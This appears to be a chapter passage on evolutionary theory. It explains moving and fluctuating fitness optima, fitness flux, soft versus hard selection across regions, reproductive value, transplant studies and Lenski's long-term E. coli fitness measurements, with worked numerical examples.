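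## When the environment changes over time

A change in the climate, the food supply or another species can change which type is fittest, even if the population's own make-up stays the same. Under a steady trend, such as a warming climate, selection can go on improving a population indefinitely without raising its mean fitness. When conditions fluctuate, as in a run of wet and dry years, the type with the highest average fitness can still lose in the long run.

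### A best value that keeps moving

Grafen's model of a population trailing a moving optimum belongs to a family that Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended their work in 1995. Both pairs wanted to know how fast an environment can change before a population dies out. Bürger and Krall (2004) set out the model and its main results in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*.

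Fitness depends on one trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs, and falls off in a bell curve on either side of an optimum value, θ:

W(z) = exp[−(z − θ)² / (2ω²)]

Here z is an individual's trait value and ω is the width of the curve, so a small ω means strong selection. The optimum moves by k each generation. Trait values in the population also form a bell curve, with variance P, of which V_A is the additive genetic variance. The distance between the population's mean and the optimum is the lag, d. Averaging W over the whole population gives

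W̄ = [ω / √(ω² + P)] × exp[−d² / (2(ω² + P))]

The term in square brackets is the loss from variation among individuals, which would remain even if the mean were exactly at the optimum. The exponential is the loss from the lag.

The breeder's equation shows how fast the population can follow. Individuals closer to the optimum survive better, so the survivors' mean is closer to it by S = Pd/(ω² + P). Multiplying S by the heritability, V_A/P, gives the response:

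R = V_A × d / (ω² + P)

A population that starts at the optimum has no lag, so at first it barely responds when the optimum begins to move. As the lag grows, so does the response, until the mean moves as fast as the optimum. Setting R equal to k gives the steady lag:

d = k(ω² + P) / V_A

If k is 0.05, ω² + P is 10 and V_A is 0.5, the lag settles at 1 trait unit. It reaches half of this after about 14 generations and 90% after 45. Since exp(−1/20) is 0.951, the lag lowers the population's mean fitness by about 5%.

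In each generation after that, selection adds about 0.005 to the logarithm of mean fitness and the movement of the optimum (Fisher's deterioration) removes the same amount, so mean fitness stays constant, as in Grafen's example. Selection's contribution equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which here is V_A × d²/(ω² + P)².

The size of selection's contribution does not measure how well adapted the population is. The expression for the variance becomes k²/V_A when the steady lag is substituted into it, and this does not contain the width of the fitness curve. In a second population with weaker selection, ω² + P might be 40. Its lag would be 4 units and would reduce mean fitness by 18%, but selection would still add 0.005 per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that on a flatter curve, a population has to fall further behind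 before selection is strong enough to move it at the required speed.

More genetic variance would reduce the lag, and V_A does tend to increase once the optimum starts to move, because rare alleles become more common. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, it can rise up to fourfold in large populations. Bürger and Krall point out that the increase depends on the genetic system and that no optimum principle directly guides it. The increase therefore need not mean that evolution is maximising mean fitness. In asexual populations, V_A usually does not increase.

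### How fast is too fast

Suppose that the average individual would leave B surviving offspring if the population's mean were at the optimum and there were no crowding. The population can replace itself as long as the lag does not reduce this number below 1. The largest lag it can tolerate is therefore √(2(ω² + P) ln B), and the corresponding speed of the optimum is

k_c = V_A × √(2 ln B / (ω² + P))

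This is the critical rate of change, and Bürger and Krall give a nearly identical formula. If B is 2 and the other values match the first example, the population can tolerate a lag of 3.7 units and an optimum that moves by 0.186 per generation.

An optimum that moves by 0.25 per generation moves too fast for the population to survive, but numbers do not fall immediately. For about 27 generations, the lag is small enough that the population still produces a surplus of young, so a census would show no decline. Numbers then fall, and Bürger and Krall note that this final phase is usually much shorter. The population dies out because all its members, even the best adapted, have low fitness. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that Haldane's cost of selection is not the usual cause of extinction here.

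At the critical rate, selection adds 0.069 to log mean fitness every generation, 14 times as much as in the first example. So the gain that Fisher's theorem measures is larger in a population on the edge of extinction than in one that easily keeps up with the changing environment.

Theorists often put the highest sustainable rate of change at around 0.1 standard deviations of the trait per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski defend this as a rule of thumb, though strong selection, high heritability or a large population can raise it. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* simulated populations under a range of conditions and found a median rate of trait change of 0.056 standard deviations per generation and a median time to extinction of 141 generations. Populations can evolve faster for a while, but this can involve many deaths.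 During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

If the optimum jumps once and then stops, the standard of fitness is fixed from then on. In the example, a jump of 5 units cuts the average number of surviving offspring from 2 to 0.57. The lag then shrinks by 5% each generation, so mean fitness keeps rising. After six generations the population can replace itself again, but by then it has fallen to about 18% of its original size. A population of 20,000 would recover, while one of 20 would be down to three or four individuals and could easily die out by chance.

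### Fitness seascapes and fitness flux

Mustonen and Lässig (2009), in *From fitness landscapes to seascapes*, replace Wright's landscape with a "seascape", a surface that changes shape over time, to distinguish adaptation from repair. On a static landscape, drift occasionally fixes a slightly harmful mutation, and selection later fixes another that compensates for it. In the long run, beneficial changes of a given size are exactly as frequent as harmful ones of the same size. A beneficial mutation in a genome therefore doesn't by itself show that the population has adapted to anything new.

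On a seascape, beneficial changes outnumber harmful ones. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* explains that selection has usually made the current variant better than a random alternative, so a random change in the fitness values tends to reduce its advantage. If the best of the 20 amino acids occupies a site in a protein and all 20 fitnesses are redrawn at random, the chance that it is still the best is only 1 in 20. Selection then favours a replacement, which remains until the next redraw. Mean fitness need not increase over many such cycles.

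Mustonen and Lässig measure this kind of adaptation by fitness flux. At each step, they multiply the change in a type's frequency, Δx, by its selective advantage at that moment, s. The running total is the cumulative flux:

Φ = Σ s(tᵢ) × Δxᵢ

Suppose that type B, with a fitness of 1.5, increases from 50% to 90% of a population while type A has a fitness of 1.2. B's advantage in growth rate is ln(1.5/1.2), or 0.223, and its frequency rises by 0.4, so the flux is 0.223 × 0.4, or 0.089. The two types then exchange fitnesses, and A recovers from 10% to 50%, which adds another 0.089. The population is back to an equal mix with a mean fitness of 1.35, as at the start, but the total flux has risen from zero to 0.179.

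If the fitnesses had not changed, B could have fallen back to 50% only by chance and against selection. That fall would have counted as −0.089, making the total zero. On a fixed landscape, the total flux is the difference in height between the start and the finish, whatever path the population takes. On a seascape, the total depends on the path because each step is measured using the fitnesses at that time. The cycle of three bacterial strains has the same effect without any outside change, since every replacement adds to the total.

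The total flux therefore doesn't measure how much fitter a population has become. In the moving-optimum example, 100 generations at the steady lag produce a flux of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of 1.65. Comparing the descendants with their ancestors in the same environment gives a different ratio, and which population is fitter depends on the environment used. In the current environment, the descendants would have 5.8 times the ancestors' mean fitness, but in the original environment, the ancestors would have 2.1 times the descendants' mean fitness.

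In 2010, Mustonen and Lässig, in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, proved a theorem about the total. They compare each possible history of a population with the same history run backwards, in which every gain becomes a loss. The probabilities of the two are related by

P(reverse) = P(forward) × exp(−NΦ + ΔH)

N is the effective population size, which determines the strength of drift. H is the logarithm of how probable the population's state is, divided by how probable it would be under mutation and drift alone. ΔH is the change in H from the start to the end. The probabilities of all the reversed histories must add up to 1, so the average of exp(−NΦ + ΔH) over all forward histories is also 1. Since the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, it follows that

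N × (average Φ) ≥ average ΔH

If selection keeps changing but the probabilities of the population's possible states no longer change, ΔH averages zero. The average flux is then positive, except in the balanced equilibrium of a static landscape, where it is zero. When selection is strong enough for chance to be unimportant, the flux accumulates at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem.

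The result concerns averages over many possible histories, so an individual population can still have a negative flux. Even the average can be negative for a time if the population shrinks, because drift then becomes stronger and harmful mutations accumulate. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* adds that the original proof approximates evolution as a diffusion process and assumes that mutation and drift alone would reach a balanced equilibrium.

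Genomes show both patterns. Mustonen and Lässig studied short stretches of yeast DNA to which a regulatory protein binds. The fitness differences between matching sites in two species were almost symmetrical, as expected if beneficial changes only repaired earlier damage. Their 2007 paper, *Adaptations to fluctuating selection in Drosophila*, found that selection in fruit flies changes nearly as fast as neutral mutations accumulate. The scaled flux, NΦ, was around 10 per substitution, a clear sign of adaptation.

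Fitness flux can also reveal adaptation that doesn't show up in an average. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* models antibodies and viruses that evolve against each other. If the average binding between them stays constant over time, the flux shows whether neither side is under selection or both are adapting rapidly and cancelling out each other's gains.

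But cumulative flux is not an optimisation target, because the same state can have different totals. The equal mix of A and B had a total of zero on one occasion and 0.179 on another. Cumulative flux measures how much adapting a population has done, much as an odometer measures how far a car has travelled.

### Good years and bad years

An environment can fluctuate too fast for a population to adapt to each change. Mustonen and Lässig find that if a variant's advantage reverses many times while the variant is spreading, its fate depends little on selection at any one moment. To predict its fate, biologists need to combine the effects of good and bad periods.

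Suppose an asexual type has a fitness of 2 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, and the two alternate. Its average fitness is 1.25, but its numbers double and then halve, so it does not grow. A steady type with a fitness of 1.1 every year grows by 21% over the same two years. If each type starts with 100 individuals, then after 20 years the fluctuating type still has 100 and the steady type has 673.

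Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of T successive fitnesses. Its logarithm is the ordinary average of the log fitnesses. The fluctuating type has a geometric mean of √(2 × 0.5), or 1. A larger spread around the same ordinary average lowers the geometric mean, and a single fitness of zero makes it zero.

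If good and bad years occur at random with equal probability, however, the fluctuating type has the higher expected number of descendants. After 20 years, its expected number is 1.25²⁰, or about 87 times its starting number, compared with 6.7 times for the steady type. A few histories with exceptionally many good years account for most of that expected number. The fluctuating type is ahead in only about a quarter of possible histories after 20 years, and in about a tenth after 100.

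The geometric mean explains why organisms may give up some success in good years to avoid disaster in bad ones, a strategy known as bet-hedging. Smith and colleagues use the example of annual plants whose seeds can stay dormant in the soil. The table ignores crowding and assumes that a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a drought, that each kind of year is equally likely, and that 80% of dormant seeds survive until the next year.

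| Share of seeds that germinate | Fitness in a good year | Fitness in a drought | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.72 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 0.93 |
| 37.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Plants whose seeds all germinate have the highest average fitness but die out in the first drought. Only plants with a germination rate of 37.5% maintain their numbers in the long run. Without droughts, it would be best for every seed to germinate. If wet soil reliably predicted a good year, selection could favour germination in response to moisture over a fixed germination rate.

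The geometric mean is still not a complete guide in a finite population. Smith and colleagues found that the germination rate most likely to take over a population was lower than the rate with the highest geometric mean, because larger swings in numbers make a lineage more likely to die out. Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, also conclude that the geometric mean misrepresents the overall effect of selection when drift is present, and propose a measure based on the average change in frequency that selection is expected to cause.

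### A surface that does not move with the weather

In 2007 Lande proposed a way to recover something like Wright's landscape in a fluctuating environment. His measure, expected relative fitness, is a type's fitness in each environment divided by the population's mean fitness in that environment, averaged over environments. When fluctuations are small, differences between types in this measure come from each type's average growth rate minus the covariance of its growth rate with the population's. The covariance is subtracted because growing fast when the whole population does hardly increases a type's share.

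In an equal mix of the fluctuating and steady types, mean fitness is 1.55 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones. The fluctuating type's relative fitness is 1.29 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, which averages 0.96. The steady type's averages 1.04, so we should expect it to become more common.

Let p be the frequency of the fluctuating type and q that of the steady type. In the formula from the first section, Δp is pq times the difference between their fitnesses divided by W̄, and this fraction is the slope of ln W̄ as p changes. Averaged over all environments, the change in p is therefore pq times the slope of the average of ln W̄. That average is the long-run growth rate of a population held at a given mix of types. It depends on the mix but not on the current year's environment, so it defines a fixed landscape on which the population's next step is, on average, uphill.

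This does not guarantee that the population reaches the top. In the example, the surface is highest when about 31% of the population is the fluctuating type, and a population held at that mix would grow by 12.3% a year, compared with 10% for the steady type alone. But each pair of good and bad years divides the ratio of fluctuating to steady individuals by 1.21. The fluctuating type's share therefore shrinks towards zero whatever its starting frequency, and the population ends up growing at 10%. The expected next step differs from the eventual outcome for the same reason that the expected number of descendants was misleading.

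The mean-fitness surface is a better guide for a trait that many genes influence, if genetic variance persists as the mean changes. If the optimum fluctuates around a constant average, the average of ln W̄ is highest when the population's mean trait equals that average. Selection moves the mean trait towards this value, although each year's weather displaces it.

Whether a population benefits from following the fluctuations depends on how predictable they are. Bürger and Krall report a result of Brian Charlesworth's, in which c is the correlation between the optimum in one generation and the next. V_θ is the variance of the optimum, and V_S is ω² plus the non-genetic variance in the trait. More genetic variance raises expected log mean fitness if

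V_θ / V_S > 2(1 − c) / (1 + c)

The ratio has to exceed 2 when there is no correlation, but only about 0.11 when the correlation is 0.9. Without correlation, a population that adapts to this year's conditions is often worse prepared for next year's.

All of these averages require a stable distribution of environments. In the seed example, a germination rate of 37.5% is best only if half of all years are good. If 80% are good, the best rate is 75%, and a population that keeps the old rate grows by a factor of 1.52 a year instead of 1.84. If droughts become steadily rarer, the best germination rate will keep rising, and the population's rate will lag behind it.

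The long-run growth rate can serve as a fixed standard only where past environments are a reliable guide to future ones. Averaging over a longer period to include the trend doesn't remove this limit. Any finite record of weather has an average, so we can always calculate an optimum from the complete record, even if conditions never settle down, but we would be choosing the target afterwards. Bürger and Lynch found in 1995 that adding even mild random fluctuations to a steady trend can shorten the expected time to extinction by a factor of ten or more.

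### Optima in the wild

Biologists have looked for moving and fluctuating optima in animals' breeding dates. *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date* (de Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues, 2020) documents that selection favours intermediate dates in some birds and mammals, and that the best date varies over time.

A large gap between a population and its optimum does not show that the optimum has moved. *Can threatened species adapt in a restored habitat* studied the hihi, a threatened New Zealand bird, and estimated a single best laying date by counting how many young from each brood joined the population. The best date was 5 October (95% interval 28 September to 16 October), but the most common laying date was 1 November, 27 days later. Despite this strong selection for earlier laying, the study predicts no evolutionary response. In the moving-optimum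 model, a trait without additive genetic variance stays where it is, however far it is from the optimum.

Persistent selection in the same direction is evidence of a steady lag. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* combined studies of the timing of events such as breeding, and found selection with no trend in strength over the years. The moving-optimum model predicts this pattern for populations that lag behind a changing climate by a constant amount.

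For great tits in the Hoge Veluwe, a Dutch national park, the best laying date fluctuates from year to year and also follows a longer-term trend. The birds use spring temperature to time their laying so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful, which lets them adjust to some of this variation without genetic change. According to *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, which used records from 1973 to 2016, climate change has created a mismatch between the birds' breeding and the caterpillar peak and has strengthened selection for earlier laying. Kopp and Matuszewski report that Phillip Gienapp and colleagues tried to apply Bürger and Lynch's model to a Dutch great tit population and predicted that, even under a mild climate scenario, the optimum would move at close to the highest rate the birds could sustain. The average of the best laying dates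 since 1973 would therefore be a poor guide to the date that selection will favour in the coming decades.

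## When fitness differs between regions

A plant that does well on a wet hillside may struggle in a dry valley nearby, so the fittest trait can differ between two populations of one species in the same year. To calculate a mean fitness for the whole species, we have to average over regions, and the result depends on how much weight we give each region.

### Soft and hard selection

Under soft selection, which Howard Levene analysed in 1953, each region contributes a fixed number of adults to the next generation, regardless of its inhabitants' fitness. Under hard selection, a region's contribution is proportional to the mean fitness of its inhabitants. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, traces this distinction to a 1955 paper by Dempster. According to the survey, soft selection is a good approximation if individuals compete for resources within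 their own region, and hard selection applies if crowding limits only the total population.

Suppose an asexual species has 200 adults living in two regions. Each generation, the adults scatter evenly over both regions, breed and die. An adult of type A leaves 15 young in region 1 and 5 in region 2, while an adult of type B leaves 9 in either region. We define fitness as the number of young an adult leaves, before crowding removes any, divided by ten. Type A then has a fitness of 1.5 in region 1 and 0.5 in region 2, and type B has a fitness of 0.9 in both.

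The population starts with equal numbers of A and B. Region 1 produces 750 young of type A and 450 of type B, and region 2 produces 250 and 450. Under hard selection, all 1,900 young compete for the same 200 places. Since 1,000 of them are of type A, A's frequency rises from 50% to 52.6%. Under soft selection, the young in each region compete for that region's 100 places. A takes 62.5% of the places in region 1 and 35.7% in region 2, so its overall frequency falls to 49.1%. A produces a large surplus of young in region 1, but much of it is wasted under soft selection because those young compete with one another for the same 100 places.

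The long-run outcomes also differ. Under hard selection, only the arithmetic mean over regions matters. A's is 1.0 and B's is 0.9, so A takes over. Under soft selection, if p is the frequency of A, its frequency in the next generation is

p′ = p × [½ × 1.5/W̄₁ + ½ × 0.5/W̄₂]

W̄₁ and W̄₂ are the regional mean fitnesses, 0.9 + 0.6p and 0.9 − 0.4p. Kisdi (2001) gives the general form of this equation. The frequency stops changing when the bracket equals 1, at p = 0.375. Both types persist because each gains when it is rare. A few A individuals among B multiply by 1.11 per generation. A few B individuals among A multiply by 1.2, mainly because A competes poorly in region 2.

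| Population | Mean in region 1 | Mean in region 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 37.5% A | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.919 |
| 90% A | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.882 |
| All A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.866 |

A population that starts with 90% A moves up the table to 37.5%. Its arithmetic mean falls from 0.99 to 0.9375, so it produces fewer young, while the geometric mean of the two regional means rises from 0.882 to 0.919. To see why, write G for the geometric mean, so that ln G = ½ ln W̄₁ + ½ ln W̄₂. With q as the frequency of B, the equation for p′ rearranges to

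Δp = pq × (slope of ln G as p changes)

The population therefore always evolves toward higher G. Bürger gives the corresponding theorem for sexual populations. If all adults mix each generation and regional fitnesses are constant, soft selection never lowers the geometric mean of the regions' mean fitnesses, weighted by each region's share of adults.

Lande's surface for a fluctuating environment has the same form, but it described only the average step. Here the population reaches the peak because every generation includes both regions. If the two sets of conditions alternated between years instead, B would displace A, because B's geometric mean fitness over time is 0.9 and A's is 0.866.

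Bürger treats soft and hard selection as the extremes of a broad range of possibilities. Suppose a region's output of adults rises with the square root of its output of young, so that a region with four times as many young supplies twice as many adults. The same algebra shows that selection now increases another average, which we get by averaging the square roots of the regional means and squaring the result. This average is highest when 75% of the population is A. With the same fitnesses, then, the end point is 37.5%, 75% or 100% A, depending on how crowding limits numbers.

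The sizes of the regions matter too. Under soft selection, A and B both persist only if region 1 supplies between 40% and 67% of the adults. Draining a marsh could therefore change which type takes over, even if fitnesses within each region stayed the same. When fitnesses vary little between regions, the distinction between soft and hard selection matters less, because the arithmetic and geometric means are almost equal. If A's fitnesses were 1.05 and 0.95 and B's were 0.99 in both regions, A would take over under either kind of selection.

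Some biologists define hard and soft selection at the level of the individual. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* calls selection hard if an individual's success depends only on how well its own traits suit the surroundings, and soft if it depends on how those traits compare with its competitors'. Body size, for example, can be under hard selection through its effect on keeping warm and under soft selection through fights over territory. The two usages overlap because local crowding makes each individual's chance of getting a place depend on its neighbours.

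### Levene's condition for sexual populations

In a sexual species with two copies of each gene, a rare allele occurs almost entirely in heterozygotes, which carry one copy of each allele. Set the heterozygote's fitness to 1 in every region, and let y be the fitness there of individuals with two copies of the common allele. The rare allele then multiplies by 1/y in that region. If c is the region's share of adults, the rare allele spreads under soft selection when

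Σ c/y > 1

This condition holds exactly when the harmonic mean of y is below 1. Levene showed that both alleles persist if each allele meets the condition when rare.

Suppose one homozygote (an individual with two copies of the same allele) has a fitness of 1.5 in region 1 and 0.6 in region 2, and the other has the reverse. If the regions are the same size, the sum is ½ × (1/1.5 + 1/0.6), or 1.17, for both alleles, which exceeds 1, so soft selection maintains both. Hard selection maintains both only if the heterozygote has the highest arithmetic mean fitness. Its mean is 1.0 and both homozygotes' means are 1.05, so neither allele can spread when rare, and whichever starts out more common takes over.

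Orr says only that spatial variation can maintain genetic variation under certain conditions that depend on how selection acts. Levene's condition is that the heterozygote must have the highest harmonic mean fitness after we divide all fitnesses in each region by the heterozygote's. Without that division, the comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose that both homozygotes have a fitness of 1 everywhere and the heterozygote has 1.6 in one region and 0.6 in the other. The heterozygote's undivided harmonic mean is 0.87, below the homozygotes' 1, but a rare allele multiplies by an average of 1.1 across the two regions, so both alleles persist.

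Weak selection rarely satisfies the condition. If the homozygotes have fitnesses of 1.01 and 0.99 in one region and the reverse in the other, Bürger's formula requires each region to supply between 49.5% and 50.5% of the adults. With fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5, the range widens to 25% to 75%. Bürger also tested a million random combinations of fitnesses and region sizes in which the heterozygote was intermediate. With two regions and fitness effects of up to 20%, soft selection protected both alleles in 11.5% of cases. With ten regions and effects of up to 100%, it did so in 79%.

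Experimental evidence is scarce. According to *Killing them softly*, nobody has clearly demonstrated the theory's most consistent prediction, that hard selection maintains less variation than soft selection. In one of the few attempts, Bell kept mixed strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas* in a varied environment for 50 generations and regulated their numbers in different ways. Substantial genetic variation persisted under every regime. But the environment was a mixture of nutrients rather than separate patches, so it did not closely match the models.

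### When few individuals move

In Levene's model, all adults mix every generation. If most adults instead stay near home, each region's population can adapt to its own conditions, but immigrants keep bringing in alleles that suit other places.

Bürger analyses an island that receives immigrants from a mainland. Suppose that individuals with two, one and no copies of an island allele have fitnesses of 1 + s, 1 and 1 − s on the island. Each generation, immigrants without the allele make up a fraction m of the island's breeding adults. The allele's frequency settles at

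p = (1 − m/s) / (1 + m)

With a selection coefficient s of 0.1 and a migration rate m of 0.02, the frequency of the island allele settles at 78.4%. Each generation, selection raises it to 80.0% and immigration lowers it back to 78.4%. Mean fitness on the island stays at 1.057, although it would be 1.10 if everyone had two copies of the allele. If m rises to 0.1, the island allele disappears even though it is the fitter one there.

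Bürger gives a quantity that never decreases in this model. In the example it is W̄^(1−m) × q^(2m), where W̄ is mean fitness and q is the frequency of the mainland allele. The quantity increases with local fitness and with resemblance to the immigrants, so it peaks where mean fitness is below its maximum.

In the same way, gene flow keeps traits influenced by many genes from reaching their local optima. Suppose that the best trait value is +2 in one region and −2 in the other, and that selection moves each regional mean 5% of the way towards its optimum per generation, as in the earlier moving-optimum example. If the regions exchange 1% of their populations each generation, their means settle at about +1.4 and −1.4, and mean fitness is about 2% lower than it would be at the optimum. If they exchange 5%, the means settle at about +0.6 and −0.6, and the loss rises to 9%.

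More mixing can change which type is best overall. In an example that Bürger takes from Nagylaki and Lou, one allele contributes 1 unit of fitness in region 1 and nothing in region 2, a second does the reverse, and a generalist allele contributes 0.6 in both. Without migration, each region ends up with its own specialist. With complete mixing and soft selection, the generalist replaces both specialists and the average contribution falls from 1 to 0.6, because a specialist's descendants now spend half their time in a region where their allele contributes nothing.

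When migration between regions is restricted, there may be no quantity that selection always increases. Bürger reports Ethan Akin's finding that a continuous-time model with three regions and two alleles can contain cycles, even though the fitnesses within each region are constant. No quantity can rise all the way round a cycle, because the population returns to its starting state. These cycles are unstable, so a real population would soon leave one, but they show that such models have no general rule that some quantity rises until the population stops changing.

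### Regions that leave few descendants

A simple average of fitness gives every individual equal weight, even if those in one region contribute almost nothing to later generations. The alternative is to weight individuals by reproductive value, which Fisher introduced in 1930 to compare people of different ages. The reproductive value of a region's population is the share of the distant future population that will descend from it, assuming no heritable differences in fitness.

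Suppose that crowding keeps a core region and a marginal region at equal size. In each generation, 20% of the adults in the margin come from the core, but only 1% of those in the core come from the margin. Let v be the core's reproductive value, so that the margin's is 1 − v. When the two flows of ancestry balance,

v × 0.01 = (1 − v) × 0.20

This gives v = 0.952. Although each region holds half of the population, about 95% of distant descendants will trace back to individuals now in the core, so each individual there has 20 times the weight of one in the margin. If nobody left the margin, its weight would be zero however many individuals lived there.

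Suppose a new type has 1% higher fitness than the original in the core and 5% lower fitness in the margin. The new type spreads, even though its average advantage by headcount is −2%. Weighted by reproductive value, its advantage is 0.952 × 1% − 0.048 × 5%, or +0.7%. Bürger's survey includes a general result of this kind: a rare type is certain to increase if the geometric mean of its regional fitnesses relative to the residents, weighted by reproductive value, exceeds 1. In the example, the new type eventually replaces the original in both regions, and mean fitness by headcount falls by 2%.

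Reproductive value also corrects for movement. If genetically identical individuals happen to move from a poor region to a rich one, their mean number of offspring rises without any selection. In a constant environment without crowding, total reproductive value grows at the same rate from the start, wherever the individuals live. But reproductive values describe a variant's fate well only if selection is weak compared with migration. Descendants of mainland individuals eventually replace all neutral ancestry on Bürger's island, so the island has a reproductive value of zero. An allele with a large enough local advantage can still persist there.

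### Transplant experiments

Biologists test for regional differences in fitness with reciprocal transplants. They raise members of two populations at both populations' home sites and compare their survival and reproduction. Hereford (2009), in *A Quantitative Survey of Local Adaptation and Fitness Trade-Offs*, combined 74 such studies, 50 of them on plants and 21 on animals. He included only field experiments that measured survival or reproduction directly, and calculated relative fitness by dividing each population's fitness by the mean fitness of all populations at the same site in the same year.

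Across 777 comparisons, the native population's advantage over the foreign one averaged 45% of the site's mean fitness. Natives did better than foreigners in 65% of comparisons, and at least as well in 71%. In 48% of paired comparisons, each population did better than the other at its own home site. In another 43%, one population did better at both sites. The correlation between a population's advantage at home and its advantage at the other site was only −0.14 (95% interval −0.27 to −0.03), so adapting to one place did not usually greatly reduce fitness elsewhere.

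Even these figures may exaggerate regional differences. Hereford points out that researchers often chose populations they expected to differ, sometimes from opposite ends of a continent or a steep mountain slope. He suspects that drift explains many of the cases in which natives did worse, since gene flow between two populations should make them equally fit rather than make the natives less fit.

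The choice of comparison also affects the result. *Local Adaptation Is Highest in Populations With Stable Long Term Growth* (2025) distinguishes a "local–foreign" measure, which compares two populations at one site, from a "home–away" measure, which compares one population at two sites. Suppose A is native to region 1 of the earlier example and B to region 2. Each is fitter than the other in its native region, A by 0.6 and B by 0.4. But A's fitness is 1.0 higher at home than away, while B's is the same in both places. The home–away measure partly reflects how good the home site is for any population.

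The same paper's experiment followed 40 combinations of source population and site in two cohorts. A population's origin affected absolute fitness at 16 of the 20 sites tested. The second cohort received 60% less rain during the growing season and had much lower fitness, but nearly every combination in both cohorts more than replaced itself. Dividing fitness by the site mean would have removed most of the difference in fitness between the cohorts.

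Adaptation to local conditions can differ between the edges of a species' range. *Adaptation across geographic ranges is consistent with strong selection in marginal climates* (2021) combined transplant studies across broad geographic areas. Populations from the edge nearest the pole had 31% lower relative fitness at home than populations brought in from elsewhere. Those from the edge nearest the equator had a 16% advantage at home, even though they did poorly on average across all sites.

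A home advantage can also disappear over time. Gorton, Benning and colleagues (2022), in *The spatial scale of adaptation in a native annual plant*, planted common ragweed from 22 populations, spanning about 1,200 km from north to south, in four gardens. They found local adaptation in the northernmost garden but maladaptation in two others. Bontrager, Muir and colleagues, in *Climate warming weakens local adaptation*, link the loss of home advantage to rising temperatures, which is consistent with local optima moving away from the populations.

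### Choosing the average

When fitness differs between regions, mean fitness is still defined for any given generation once we choose how much each region counts. A conservation biologist who wants to know how many young a species produces needs to weight regions by population size, while someone predicting which type will spread needs weights that reflect migration and crowding.

An optimisation target has to be an average that selection tends to increase, which leaves less freedom in choosing one. In the example of A and B, that average is the arithmetic mean under hard selection and the geometric mean under soft selection. Biologists must choose between the two means by measuring where crowding acts, before they see which type spreads.

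Stating the weights is therefore enough to define the target when all adults mix and the regional fitnesses, the region sizes and the form of crowding stay constant. When migration is restricted, it is not enough in general, because no weighted average can keep rising through Akin's cycles. We also cannot calculate a species-wide mean from Hereford's 777 estimates alone, because each is relative to the mean fitness at its own site.

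## What measurements of mean fitness show

Hereford's transplant studies lack a common reference, as does most fieldwork, because biologists cannot bring back a wild population's ancestors to compete with their descendants. They can do this with microbes, which survive freezing.

### Bacteria against a frozen ancestor

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers maintain them. Every day, they move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where a small amount of glucose limits growth. The bacteria multiply 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations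 when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to freeze them all.

To measure a population's mean fitness, researchers thaw a sample and mix it with the ancestor in the experiment's usual medium. A harmless genetic marker turns one competitor's colonies red and the other's white, so they can count both before and after the competition. Relative fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's in the same flask, whereas the earlier examples used ratios of offspring numbers. At a relative fitness of 1.7, evolved cells double 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor. If an equal mixture grows 100-fold in a day, the ancestor multiplies about 21-fold and the evolved cells about 179-fold, which makes the evolved cells nearly 90% of the final mixture.

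In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. With t as the number of generations, the curves are

Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves flatten over time, but the hyperbola can never exceed 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. The power law fitted better, and when the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, it predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated the improvement.

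The power law has no upper limit, but its predictions remain plausible. Under it, the first 5,000 generations raise fitness by 37%, while the 10,000 generations after the 50,000th add only 1.7%. Fitness reaches 2.25 after a million generations. Wiser and his co-authors derived a similar curve from a model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations hold one another back, and a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter.

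Such small late gains are hard to measure against the original ancestor because the weaker competitor becomes too rare to count precisely (Wiser and Lenski 2015, *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*). Lenski and colleagues therefore used a strain from generation 40,000 as the competitor. They tested nine populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 in more than 1,100 three-day competitions. Estimated mean fitness rose in all nine over both intervals, although in three populations one of the two gains was not statistically significant. The average gain over the 20,000 generations was 5.1%, compared with the 3.9% predicted by the power law and the 1.3% predicted by the hyperbola.

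Replacing the competitor is safe only if fitness is transitive, meaning C's fitness relative to A follows from C's fitness relative to B and B's relative to A. Lenski and colleagues checked this by using the older competitions against the ancestor to predict the new results at generation 60,000. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.82, and the predictions were too low for four populations and too high for five. In an earlier study, hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population showed no significant departure from transitivity.

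### Why mean fitness behaves like a target here

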